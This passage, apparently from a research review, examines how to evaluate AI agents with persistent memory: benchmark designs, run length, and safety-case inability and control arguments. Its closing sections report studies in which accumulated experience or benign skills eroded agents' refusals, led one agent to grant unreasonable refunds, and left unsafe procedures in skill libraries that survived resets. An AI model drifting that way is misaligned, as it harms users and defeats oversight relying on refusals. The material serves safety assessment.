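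Training without resets can also help a robot cope with unfamiliar starting positions. Sharma and colleagues tested this on the mug task after training. The score of the robot trained with frequent resets fell by 37.4%, while the scores of two robots trained without them fell by 2% and 14.3%. Frequent resets had kept the first robot near its usual starting and finishing positions, so it had less practice elsewhere.

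They also distinguish two ways to score such an agent. In *deployment* evaluation, the agent trains without resets and is then tested from a standard starting position. *Continuing* evaluation counts all the reward the agent earns over its lifetime, including during learning. The best method on one measure was not always the best on the other. For a language agent, a warm-start test resembles deployment evaluation, and the average score over a task stream resembles continuing evaluation.

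Some mistakes cannot be undone, such as a robot arm pushing an object out of its own reach. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) treats reversibility as a separate dimension to measure.

### Fixed and changing weights

AgarCL shows what can happen when an agent stops updating its weights. It is based on Agar.io, a game in which a cell grows by eating pellets and smaller cells. If a larger cell eats the agent, the agent restarts as a small cell, but the game continues and the larger cell keeps the mass it gained. As the agent grows, it moves more slowly and sees more of the arena, so growing changes the problem it has to solve.

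Mohamed and colleagues trained agents in an easier version of the environment with more food, then froze their weights after 32 or 48 million steps. The frozen agents did well at first, but their performance eventually collapsed. The collapse did not happen in a version with four rivals instead of eight. Whether a frozen agent is good enough therefore depends on the environment, and a short test could miss the collapse.

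They also compared small versions of the game with and without resets. In the simplest version, the agent only has to follow a square trail of pellets. With regular resets, all three standard learning methods performed about as well as a person. Without resets, none succeeded, because an agent that lost sight of the trail had to find it again by itself.

These results do not transfer directly to language agents, which start with broad knowledge and can adapt through their context without changing their weights. Most of the agent benchmarks in the table test only adaptation through context. Asawa and colleagues, for example, did not evaluate any system that learns by changing its weights.

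Training can still affect how well a language model copes without resets. Froger and colleagues tested Muse Glimmer-30B, a model that scored 20.2 points lower on coding tasks in persistent sessions than in fresh ones. Reinforcement learning on separate tasks left the gap at 21.9 points. Training on sequences of six tasks, each following a long earlier history, cut it to 6.0 points, although the training tasks involved no software engineering. Adding the long history to single-task training cut the gap to 6.3 points, so most of the improvement came from the history. A poor result in a persistent session may therefore reflect the model's training, and further training could remove the weakness.

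### Continual AutoResearch

Continual AutoResearch, published by Qin and colleagues in November 2026, compares persistent and fresh versions of five agents on machine-learning research. The persistent agent keeps its session and workspace between tasks, including code and experimental results, while the fresh agent starts each task with a new session and an empty workspace. Both have the same model, data and time limit, and neither receives its score on the hidden test data.

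The benchmark has nine streams, covering classification, forecasting and the search for mathematical formulas. It is meant to make experience useful without letting agents resubmit an old solution. In the "shared regime" stream, for example, five classification tasks use the same table of 150 features. The value of one feature, the switch, determines which other features predict the answer. The same feature acts as the switch in every task, but the prediction rules change, so an agent can remember which feature to check but has to work out each new rule.

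Keeping state made all five agents more efficient, by 3.0 to 21.3 points, but their lead over fresh agents had mostly disappeared by the 30-minute deadline, as the next table shows. Each figure is the persistent agent's best score so far minus the fresh agent's, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Time used | Kimi K3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
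| 25% | +44.6 | +26.7 | +18.3 | +11.4 | +18.9 | +24.0 |
| 50% | +26.1 | +21.3 | +19.8 | +9.5 | +1.6 | +15.7 |
| 75% | +13.2 | +24.6 | −2.8 | +3.5 | −6.2 | +6.5 |
| Deadline | +1.7 | +6.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −0.5 | +1.2 |

The early lead seems to overstate the difference in research quality, because an agent with no working solution scores zero. Each of the five fresh agents averaged more than seven and a half minutes, a quarter of the time limit, to produce its first working solution. Much of the 24-point lead therefore comes from one agent having a working solution to submit before the other did.

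Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the five agents with a clear gain in final score, and most of its 7.6-point gain came from two of the nine streams. It gained 41.2 points on finding formulas and 18.5 on forecasting for energy systems, but an average of only 1.2 on the other seven.

One of Opus 5's streams shows how a sensible lesson can do harm. On the first task, the agent started a long experiment before saving anything and had no valid submission by the deadline. It then wrote itself a rule to save a working solution within about three minutes. It submitted something on both later tasks, but explored less. On one of them it scored 0.978 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while the fresh agent tried more approaches and reached 0.998. Competition for the computer's resources also affected this stream, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

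### Does more time remove the advantage?

Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the shared-regime stream with limits of 15, 30 and 60 minutes per task, running each comparison three times. The longer the limit, the less persistence improved the final score and efficiency. A fresh agent with more time can evidently rediscover much of what the persistent agent remembers.

The opposite held for the quality of the first solution, which persistence improved more when the limit was longer. Qin and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned more during the longer earlier tasks. But a longer limit gives the agent both more experience from earlier tasks and more time for the current one. Giving every agent the same earlier tasks and varying the limit only on the last one would separate the two effects.

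An assessor should choose a time limit that matches the threat. The early lead matters most if the agent would have to act before someone notices, and least if an attacker could let it work for days.

### Relevant, shuffled and absent memories

The main experiment can't show why persistence helps, because the persistent agent keeps its conversation, code, results and lessons all at once. It might benefit just from having a working program to copy. Qin and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with four of the models on the energy forecasting stream. Every task started in a fresh session, and the agent could receive only a set of *memory cards*. An agent had written these cards after earlier experiments to record what it had found, the evidence, its confidence and when the advice might fail.

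Agents received relevant cards from earlier tasks in the same stream, shuffled cards from an unrelated stream, or no cards. Comparing relevant cards with none measures the effect of having cards at all. Comparing relevant cards with shuffled ones shows whether it matters what the cards are about, since both groups have similar material to read.

| Model | Final score, relevant minus none | Final score, relevant minus shuffled | First solution, relevant minus shuffled | Efficiency, relevant minus shuffled |
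|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +14.7 | −0.2 | −2.9 | +25.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.0 | +0.2 | +5.9 | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +2.6 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.3 | −3.2 | +3.9 | −27.3 |

Sonnet 4.6's final score rose by 14.7 points with cards from energy forecasting and by 14.9 points with shuffled cards from an unrelated stream. GPT-5.4 also gained about the same from either set. Without the shuffled cards, Sonnet 4.6's gain could have been mistaken for the effect of what it had learned about energy forecasting.

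The content of the cards may still have been useful. In the examples that Qin and colleagues describe, the shuffled cards also came from forecasting tasks, such as predicting exchange rates, so they may have contained general advice that worked for energy data too. The agents with no cards also come from a separate set of runs, and chance differences between runs could account for some of the gain. Cards on an unrelated subject would be a stronger control.

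Relevant cards changed how the agents worked. On one solar-power task, the cards included advice to remove a repeating daily pattern and then model what remained. The agent checked the new data, found that the pattern repeated every 288 measurements rather than every 96, and adjusted the method. Its first forecast had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 for an agent with shuffled cards. By the end, the errors were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.48.

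On another task, the cards described almost the same data and named the best method so far. Sonnet 4.6 followed this advice and had a working model after 9.2 minutes, compared with 21.4 minutes with shuffled cards. However, its final error was 0.588, worse than 0.543 with shuffled cards and 0.538 with none. The relevant cards helped it start sooner but made it less likely to look for a better method.

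### How far these results reach

The memory-card results come from four tasks per model, so even large differences could be due to chance. The main experiment is also small, with three to five tasks per stream and mostly single runs.

Qin and colleagues repeated the main comparison three times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its gains in final score and first solution varied by at most 0.75 points, but its efficiency gains varied by up to 7.14. They consider this variation small relative to the overall effects, but 7.14 is more than the efficiency gains they report for GPT-5.6 Sol (6.1) and GPT-5.4 (3.0), so the evidence that persistence made these two agents more efficient is weak. The efficiency gains of about 21 points for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are much harder to attribute to chance.

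The experiments also don't show how much of the benefit came from saved code and how much from the conversation. Qin and colleagues recommend testing insights, code, transcripts and the state of running programs separately. For an agent already in use, an assessor could copy its accumulated state several times, delete a different one of these four components from each copy, and run the agent on the same tasks with each.

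## How long must a test run?

A test must run past the events that change what the agent retains, such as the first summary of its history or the first update to its weights, and then include enough tasks to measure the effect. No fixed number of tasks guarantees this. In some of the longer tests, the gain from experience appeared only late in the run or disappeared before the end, so a shorter run would have produced a different result.

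### The length of a task and the length of a stream

A test can be long because it has many short tasks, such as forty tasks of five minutes each, or because it has a single task that takes a week. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of single tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the *time horizon* as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025 and now double about every 3.6 months.

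These time-horizon figures don't determine how long a stream of tasks should be. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that each figure comes from fitting a curve that predicts an agent's success on a task from the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, and finding where the curve crosses 50%. The calculation ignores the order of the tasks, so it can't show whether an agent did better on its twentieth task because it had done the previous nineteen.

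Stream length and time per task can have opposite effects on the gain from accumulated state. A longer stream gives an agent more to reuse, but in Continual AutoResearch, the lead of agents with accumulated state shrank as they spent more time on each task. An assessor should therefore report both lengths.

### Tasks, tokens and simulated days

Benchmark lengths are hard to compare because the units differ. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of MetaClaw-Bench in simulated workdays, while other papers count tasks or tokens.

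| Test | Length of stream | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Continual AutoResearch | 3 to 5 tasks | 30 minutes per task |
| No Reset | 40 tasks | Up to 900,000 tokens of history |
| Continual Learning Bench | 12 to 120 tasks | – |
| ContinualSkillBench | 100 tasks | – |
| FutureSim | 330 questions | 95 simulated days |
| MetaClaw-Bench, Part I | 346 questions | 30 simulated workdays |
| MetaClaw-Bench, Part II | 588 questions | 14 simulated workdays |
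| *Continual Learning Exam* | 120 tasks, up to 600 levels | 130 million to 1 billion tokens, 15 to 102 hours |

The 900,000-token figure for a history counts each piece of text once, while the exam's token totals count the text again every time the model reads it.

Tasks also vary greatly in size. Many MetaClaw-Bench questions are multiple choice, but one level of the exam can require an engineer's report on which bug fixes a processor design needs. Claude Opus 5 used about 1.1 million tokens for each level it attempted.

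Agents taking the same test can face streams of different lengths. Failing a level of the exam ends that task, so with one submission per level, Opus 5 in Claude Code attempted 349 of the 600 levels, while GLM 5.3 in the OpenClaw harness attempted 157.

A simulated day is a batch of tasks with a date. MetaClaw-Bench has 30 days of 10 to 15 questions in Part I and 14 days of 42 questions in Part II, so Part II has more questions in total. Memora's simulated quarter averages 1,991 conversations. Over 30 real days, software gets updated, passwords expire, colleagues edit shared files and users change their minds, but such changes happen between simulated days only if the designers write them into the test.

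Real time also matters for agents that learn while idle. MetaClaw, which Xia and colleagues built along with the benchmark, updates the model's weights only when the user seems to be away, for example asleep, in a meeting or inactive at the keyboard for 30 minutes. So how often it learns in real use depends on the user's habits as well as the number of tasks. Xia and colleagues call their benchmark an authored simulation and caution that the size of its gains may not carry over to production.

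### Gains that appear late or disappear

MetaClaw-Bench consists of office-style command-line tasks, such as updating a project record in the right format. The agent gets feedback on its answer after each question. In March 2026, Xia and colleagues tested three versions of an agent based on Kimi K2.5 over the 30 days of Part I. The version that did not adapt averaged 21.4%, the one that wrote new skills after failures averaged 28.3%, and the one that wrote skills and also updated its weights averaged 40.6%.

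Those averages don't show that the gain grew and then disappeared. The adapting agents had their largest lead around days 11 to 22, and the version with weight updates reached nearly 80% accuracy around days 19 and 20. By the last week, all versions were doing about equally badly. A test that ended on day 20 would have shown a large gain, while one that scored only the last few days would have shown almost none. The tasks get harder throughout Part I, so the last ones may have been too hard for every version, and the agent had not necessarily forgotten anything.

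Part II showed the opposite pattern on tasks where a program checks the agent's files. The version with weight updates passed about 9% of them on days 1 to 4, 27% to 36% on days 5 to 8, and 100% on days 12 and 14. There are only 11 such tasks a day, so 9% means one success. An assessor who stopped after four days would have seen about four successes in 44 attempts and could easily have concluded that the agent wasn't learning.

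Xia and colleagues say the turning point came around day 8 because the system had by then gathered enough experience for its training to take effect. Easier tasks late in the stream could also explain some of the rise, and only the non-adapting agent's results on the same days could rule that out. Over all 14 days, the non-adapting agent had a pass rate of 18.2%, compared with 51.9% for the agent with weight updates.

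### Why a long run may not show a trend

The *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is much larger, but its results don't show whether agents improved over the run. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments in one job. In the processor example, the agent reviews the available fixes, uses that review to diagnose a faulty counter, and later adapts and tests a fix. Files and application records last only until a task ends, while the agent's memories and skills carry over to the next task.

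With a second submission allowed, the median agent passed level 1 in 62.5% of tasks and all five levels in 8.3%. Opus 5 did best, finishing 28 of the 120 tasks. The scoring counts every level an agent never reached as a failure, so the drop in pass rates from level to level doesn't mean that the agents got worse with experience.

Counting only the levels that agents reached gives the opposite trend, with the median pass rate rising from 55% at level 2 to 80% at level 5. But an agent reaches level 5 only on tasks that suit it, so the rise doesn't demonstrate learning either. The figures for later levels are also based on little data. The median agent reached level 5 in 14 tasks, and 7 of the 17 agents reached it in fewer than ten.

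The marking also gets stricter, because a submission must satisfy every item on a checklist, and the average checklist grows from 18.7 items at level 1 to 36.8 at level 5. An agent that did equally good work at both levels, with an independent 97% chance of satisfying each item, would pass 57% of level 1 checklists but only 33% of those at level 5.

A better measure would compare early and late tasks among the 120, but the published results group the tasks by level. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring what agents gain from earlier tasks would require a matching run that resets their memory before each task.

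A single final score has a similar problem. Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released in November 2025, has an agent run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. If profits grow during the year, the agent may have learned to buy and price its stock better, or it may just have more money to spend on stock.

### Do repeated improvements add up?

An agent that improves after one round of optimisation may not keep improving in later rounds. In July 2026, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi tested this in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* with *optimisers*, programs that rewrite an agent's prompt, tools or code based on its attempts. All the agents used GPT-5.5 and attempted hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work.

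Each optimiser had 200 attempts to improve the agent on 12 tasks. Wang and colleagues then added 10 new tasks, tested the agent on all 22, and gave each optimiser another 200 attempts with the full set. The agent tried each task twice in each test, and the table shows the percentage of tries that succeeded.

| Optimiser | 12 tasks, after round 1 | 22 tasks, after round 1 | 22 tasks, after round 2 |
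|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| GEPA | 70.8 | 54.5 | 72.7 |
| Meta Harness | 66.6 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2 | 72.7 | 77.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that only RELAI-VCL's gains compounded, and they credit its rule of rejecting any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. They work for RELAI, which makes RELAI-VCL.

The evidence for compounding is weak. Each agent attempted 22 tasks twice, for 44 results, so RELAI-VCL's rise from 72.7% to 77.3% represents two more successes, and Meta Harness's fall represents four fewer. GEPA's agent had one fewer success than the original. Chance could explain all three differences. Subtracting the results for the first 12 tasks also suggests that Meta Harness did slightly better than RELAI-VCL on the ten new tasks after round 1, with 14 successes in 20 attempts against 13.

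The changes to GEPA's prompt are more informative than its score. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after round 1 and 195 after round 2. Most of the additions were lessons about particular tasks, and some of these lessons seemed to contain hard-coded details. This supports the view that GEPA had fitted the agent too closely to the first 12 tasks. Two rounds are too few to show whether improvement will continue, level off or reverse, and Wang and colleagues call for tests with many more rounds.

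### The danger of extrapolating

A short test can fit very different futures. Suppose an agent's success rate after n tasks follows one of these two curves:

- **Levelling off:** 0.30 + 0.20(1 − e^(−n/15))
- **Steady growth:** 0.30 + 0.0058n

Both curves start at 30% and reach about 47% after 30 tasks. After 100 tasks, the first is at 50% and the second, a straight line, is at 88%. The straight line would pass 100% soon after task 120, so it has to level off eventually, but the results from the first 30 tasks aren't enough to tell where.

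The curves differ in shape early on, but they are never more than about four points apart during the first 30 tasks. With 20 attempts at one point in the stream, the standard error of a success rate near 40% is about 11 points, which would hide the difference.

Running the test for longer helps more than repeating it. Over the first 30 tasks, the curves differ by an average of 2.7 points, and it would take about 45 runs to make that difference twice its standard error. Over tasks 31 to 60, they differ by an average of 7.5 points, and about six runs would be enough. Six runs of 60 tasks require 360 tasks in total, while 45 runs of 30 tasks require 1,350. These estimates assume independent results and tasks of equal difficulty.

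Real learning may follow neither curve. On LifelongAgentBench's database tasks, most of Llama-3.1-8B's gain from replay came from the first four examples, whereas success on MetaClaw's file tasks stayed low for several days and then rose steeply.

Forecasts of the time horizon have had similar trouble, even with years of data. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the trend since 2019. By early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few very long tasks. The time people need for those tasks was also uncertain, since as of January METR (2026) had measured it for only 5 of its 31 tasks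 of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

The growth rate of time horizons may be more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. For a safety assessor with a fixed danger threshold, the horizons matter as much as their growth rate.

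Equal proportional increases in length may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Similarly, progress from 3 to 30 tasks in a stream may poorly predict progress from 30 to 300.

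### Cost and shortcuts

Long tests are affordable for a large developer, but controls and repeats multiply the price. One run of the exam with Opus 5 cost $411 with one submission per level and $721 with two. The cheapest run, with Tencent's model Hy3, cost $8. Ten single-submission runs with Opus 5, five with memory and five without, would cost about $4,100 if resetting the memory didn't change the price.

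The cost of running an agent that rereads its full history can grow much faster than the number of tasks. If each task adds c tokens to the history and the model reads the earlier history once per task, it reads c × n(n − 1)/2 tokens of history over n tasks. Going from 40 tasks to 100 multiplies this total by 6.3. Summaries and discounts for repeated text reduce the increase in cost.

Several shortcuts give an assessor late-stage conditions for less, but each depends on an assumption:

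| Shortcut | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Save copies of the agent's state during one long run and test them later | The copies are complete and the run was typical |
| Prepare the state by hand | It matches what the agent would have produced, including mistakes |
| Let a cheaper agent build up the state | Both agents would store similar things |
| Replace real days with simulated ones | Nothing important depends on real time |
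| Score the agent at only a few points | Nothing important happens between them |

Saved copies of an agent, which allow warm starts like those of Al-Tawaha and colleagues, usually provide the most information per task. For example, an assessor could run 100 tasks, save the agent's state after tasks 10, 30 and 100, and give each copy and a stateless control the same 50 new tasks, for a total of 300 tasks. Early luck and task order both affect the results, so the assessor should save copies from several long runs, preferably with the tasks in different orders.

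An assessor can start an agent at level 4 of the exam with files that the exam's designers prepared by hand to stand in for the first three levels. This saves time and lets weak agents attempt late levels. But the agent lacks notes it might have made in the earlier levels and avoids the consequences of errors it might have made there, so its score could be higher or lower than after a full run.

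## What can a safety assessment conclude from such tests?

Testing an agent with long-term memory can show that it has become capable of a dangerous task far more easily than it can show that the agent will stay incapable. If the agent passes the danger threshold after a month of related work, a claim that it cannot do the task is false. A low score supports that claim only if the assessor can also justify the choice of tasks, the experience the agent had before the test, and the limits on how people will use the agent.

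### The inability argument for an agent with memory

Clymer and colleagues require a system to stay incapable as it learns in use, and suggest that developers monitor its capabilities after release or forecast them. A test with memory can supply some of this evidence before release. The argument then needs four premises:

1. The test covers the dangerous task, so an agent that fails the test could not carry out the task.
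2. Before the test, the agent had the best experience it could plausibly gain in use.
3. Its score after that experience stayed below the danger threshold.
4. Nobody will use the agent in conditions that help it more than those of the test.

If any one of these is false, the argument fails.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* shows how to choose tasks for assessing the risk of cyberattacks. Developers start from a risk model, which names an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's example, an AI system helps someone with no technical training find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find a string hidden in a test system. To set the threshold, evaluators estimate how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search. The developer then has to show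 that the AI system does not raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level.

For an agent with memory, the proxy tasks also need to include something that experience could make easier, such as working in one company's network, whose layout the agent could learn. Unrelated exercises would leave this out. Users also get better at working with the agent over weeks of use, which a one-afternoon experiment with volunteers would miss.

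How good the agent's experience should be depends on the attacker. Under the template, evaluators can make a limited effort to bring out a system's abilities if the attacker is unsophisticated, but for the most capable attackers they should continue until no known technique would predictably bring a large improvement. The same rule could apply to experience. For an untrained user, a few weeks of ordinary work on one target with standard memory software may be enough. For a state agency, the assessor should add expert-written skills and earlier tasks chosen to teach what the later ones need. A state may also have data that evaluators cannot get, so under the template they should set the threshold conservatively.

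Assessors cannot prove that a particular preparation is the best one. In practice, they can try several and rerun the one that scores highest, since the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck.

The premise about future use is the hardest to defend. A developer could limit an agent's memory, wipe it every month or stop users from installing skills, but an inability argument has to hold without such safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call an argument that relies on them a *control argument*. It requires the developer to keep the model's weights secure, because anyone who has the weights can run the model with a larger memory and no wipes. A control argument may still be good, but it needs its own evidence. If the developer relies on monthly wipes, for example, the assessor should check whether users can save the agent's notes elsewhere and paste them back.

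Clymer and colleagues also tie a safety case to a deployment window and expect a new assessment before anyone extends it. A window measured in days is a poor limit for an agent with memory, because one customer's agent may do ten tasks in a month while another's may do ten thousand. The developer should state the window in tasks as well.

### Which way does each design choice err?

Whether a design choice is misleading depends on the purpose of the assessment. The table therefore separates predicting what ordinary users will see from setting an upper bound on what the agent could do. An argument that the agent is unable to do something needs the upper bound.

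| Design choice | As a prediction of ordinary use | As an upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping the whole environment between tasks | Too low if the agent would keep useful files, too high if it would keep its own mistakes | Too low |
| Random task order | About right if requests arrive in no particular order | Too low |
| Short stream | Too low if learning takes time, too high if the benefit later fades | Usually too low |
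| No headroom | Gain too low, though the score may be right | No bound to find, because the agent can already do the task |
| Perfect feedback | Usually too high | Suitable |
| Weak memory software | Too low if users have better software | Too low |

When a stateless agent already scores close to the maximum on the proxy tasks, researchers have little room to measure learning. For a safety assessor, that score is enough to reject a claim of inability, however little the agent gains from memory.

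Perfect feedback is the only choice in the table that tends to push the score up. Few customers give such prompt and accurate feedback, so the test is a poor forecast of the average customer's experience. But if the agent stays below the threshold even with perfect feedback, it would probably stay below it with vaguer or later feedback too.

Repeating the stream without the grader's verdicts is still worthwhile because agents sometimes learn the wrong lesson from accurate feedback, as the sales-forecasting agent in Continual Learning Bench did.

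Perfect feedback raises the score on a task stream, and a full wipe after every task lowers it. When a stream has both, the two errors do not cancel predictably, so a safety assessment cannot treat the score as a forecast or as an upper or lower bound.

### A worked example with a 50% threshold

Suppose an assessor has decided that an agent is dangerous if it succeeds on more than 50% of a set of proxy tasks. The assessor tests one agent three times, preparing it differently each time. The figures are invented.

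| Preparation | Score on the proxy tasks |
|---|---|
| None (cold start) | 30% |
| Related tasks in random order, files wiped between tasks | 38% |
| Related tasks in a helpful order, files kept | 47% ± 6 |

If ±6 is a 95% interval, the agent's true success rate after the last preparation could easily be anywhere from 41% to 53%. If errors are roughly normal and there is no other information, the chance that the rate is above 50% is about one in six. The evidence therefore no longer supports the claim that the agent isn't dangerous, although it doesn't show that the agent is.

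An assessor who saw only the other two results could have approved the agent in good faith, because even with the same margin of error, 38% reaches only 44%. Both results may be accurate, but they come from tests of a new agent and an agent that loses its files, and the claim of inability also covers an agent that keeps them.

The nine-point gap between the two streams comes from the order, the files or both, and these runs cannot separate the two effects. Testing an ordered stream with wiped files and a random stream with kept files would separate them. That would help a developer decide whether wiping files is a useful safeguard, but the assessor can reject the inability argument without it.

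More testing would have limited value. An interval of ±6 points at this success rate corresponds to about 270 independent attempts, and narrowing it to ±2 would take about 2,400. If the estimate stayed at 47%, the new interval would run from 45% to 49%. Its upper end would be one point below the threshold, a gap that a slightly better memory system could close. The attempts may also all start from one saved copy of the agent's memory, in which case repeating them would not show how the agent would have performed after a luckier stream of tasks.

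For this reason, Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a *margin of safety*, evidence that the system is far from the dangerous capability. One way to do this is to test easier versions of the task and see where the system begins to fail. In this example, a score of 27% ± 4 after the most helpful preparation would leave 19 points between the top of the interval and the threshold. That would reasonably support the claim if the other premises held.

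The threshold also needs scrutiny. If an attacker can try three times, can tell when an attempt has worked and loses nothing by failing, a 30% chance of success per attempt becomes a 66% chance overall, assuming the attempts are independent. A threshold of 50% per attempt makes sense only if failures set the attacker back or are likely to alert someone; otherwise, the cold-start score was already too high.

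When the inability argument fails, a developer can still argue for release on other grounds. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability and then, as systems become more powerful, on control and on evidence that the systems behave well.

### From harmless tasks to dangerous ones

Assessors often have to measure learning on harmless tasks and infer how much an agent would learn about dangerous ones. The best direct evidence on this comes from *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested five smaller models, including Qwen3-30B and GPT-5.4-nano, on pairs of related requests, one harmless and one harmful. Each agent attempted the requests with and without skills distilled from successful harmless tasks. None of the skills contained a harmful goal or instruction.

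On average, the skills raised success on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points and completion of harmful ones by 6.1. Averages calculated from the published results show how much this varied between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Change in harmless tasks completed | Change in harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench (simulated housework) | +7.4 | +12.0 |
| AgentHarm (online services and other tools) | +10.8 | +2.4 |
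| LPS-Bench (computer use) | +12.7 | +4.0 |

Experience with harmless tasks can carry over to harmful ones, but the size of the gain on harmless tasks is a poor guide to the gain on harmful ones. The housework benchmark had the smallest gain of any benchmark on harmless tasks and the largest on harmful tasks.

These figures reflect both skill and willingness. An agent that already knew how to do a harmful task but refused would also show a gain if the skills made it stop refusing. To measure ability alone, the assessor needs a version of the model that does not refuse, or proxy tasks that the model has no reason to refuse.

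The relevance of the skills given to an agent seems to matter more than the amount of text. Zhang and colleagues also counted *unsafe actions*, which break the benchmark's safety rules whether or not the agent finishes the harmful task. On harmful requests, agents took such an action in 53.4% of attempts with relevant skills, 43.4% with skills drawn at random from the same collection, and 43.1% with no skills. The added text alone therefore does not explain the increase. An assessor who hopes to infer dangerous learning from harmless learning should first check whether the two kinds of task use the same procedures.

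*Safety case template for frontier AI* mentions a check that would suit this problem, in which evaluators predict how results will generalise to untested conditions and then test those predictions. For memory, an assessor could measure gains in several harmless domains, predict the gain in a new one, and run the test. Accurate prediction looks difficult, because in tests by Asawa and colleagues the same agent gained a great deal on sales forecasting and almost nothing on poker. If predictions fail between harmless domains, assessors have little reason to trust them for a dangerous one.

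The closer a test is to the capability of concern, the fewer assumptions a safety assessment needs to draw a conclusion from it. The machine-learning tasks of Qin and colleagues are an example, because safety assessors worry about the ability to automate AI research.

### Does experience change how safely an agent behaves?

Experience can make an agent more willing to do harm as well as more able. An inability argument shouldn't depend on willingness, because its claim, as stated in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, is meant to hold even if the system tries to cause serious harm. But developers also rely on refusals to make deployed agents safe, and several studies have found that refusals can weaken as an agent gains experience.

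*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term *misevolution* for an agent's own learning taking it in a harmful direction. In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software bugs three times and wrote down strategies. Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. It refused 99.4% of requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them.

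The agent's success rate on these harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and in another 25% of cases it neither refused nor succeeded. An assessor who counted only successful harm would have missed more than half of the change in behaviour. Notes on fixing bugs seem unlikely to have taught the model how to write harmful code, so most of the change was probably in its willingness to write it. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised refusals from about 54% to 66.9%, still far below the original rate.

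The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and checked its behaviour on ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and apparently learned that refunds please customers. This was one simulation with few questions, but a test that ended at round 50 would have found no problem.

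In some of the study's most striking results, several leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had succeeded in the past but harmed users or the business. None did so without memory. But the researchers had written the misleading memories by hand, so the results show that such memories can mislead the models, but don't show how often an agent would form them in ordinary use.

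Zhang and colleagues found that improving an agent's skills on harmless tasks can make it less safe. They refined the skills of five models over 100 steps, choosing revisions only by their performance on harmless tasks. They did not attack the agents or train them on harmful requests. Compared with the initial skills, performance on harmless tasks rose by 9.6 points on average, unsafe actions by 4.9 and completed harmful tasks by 5.4.

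In a comparison of individual requests, 50 of 151 attempts that had been safe without skills became unsafe with them, while 11 of 165 unsafe attempts became safe. In 24 of the 50, the agent took an unsafe action but failed to complete the harmful task, so a test that recorded only completed tasks would have missed them.

With Qwen3-30B, the rate of unsafe actions was 6 to 16 points higher when the agent received experience as written skills than when it received the original records of the same work. Skills differ from records in length, wording and structure, and the experiment doesn't show which difference is responsible. A safety result for an agent with one kind of memory may therefore not hold if the agent is given another kind.

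#### Harm that survives a reset

Clearing the conversation does not remove an unsafe procedure that the agent has saved as a skill. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7, and wiped everything except the skill library between tasks. Agents alternated between blocks of malicious tasks and blocks of related harmless ones, then did three harmless tasks in a new session. Every combination stored unsafe procedures, and 15 went on to cause harm during the final three tasks, even though the wording of those tasks gave no hint of harm.

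These conditions were much worse than ordinary use. Half of the tasks before the final session were malicious and built around weaknesses that an automated attacker had already found. So the study shows that harm can persist through a skill library, but its rates don't estimate how often this happens in practice. In tests with OpenClaw, one of the agents, checking skills both when the agent wrote them and when it retrieved them cut the rate of harm in the final session from 21.3% to 4.0%.

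What an agent stores also affects the result. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) mixed harmful tasks into a web agent's ordinary work. When the agent saved successful executions of the harmful tasks, attacks on it succeeded more and more often. Saved refusals kept it safer but could make it less useful. Storing only successes, as LifelongAgentBench does, is therefore risky outside a benchmark, because a completed harmful task may count as a success.

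An assessor can measure these changes by running the usual refusal tests on both a fresh agent and saved copies of an experienced one. The report should give refusals, unsafe actions and completed harmful tasks separately, since experience can change them by different amounts.

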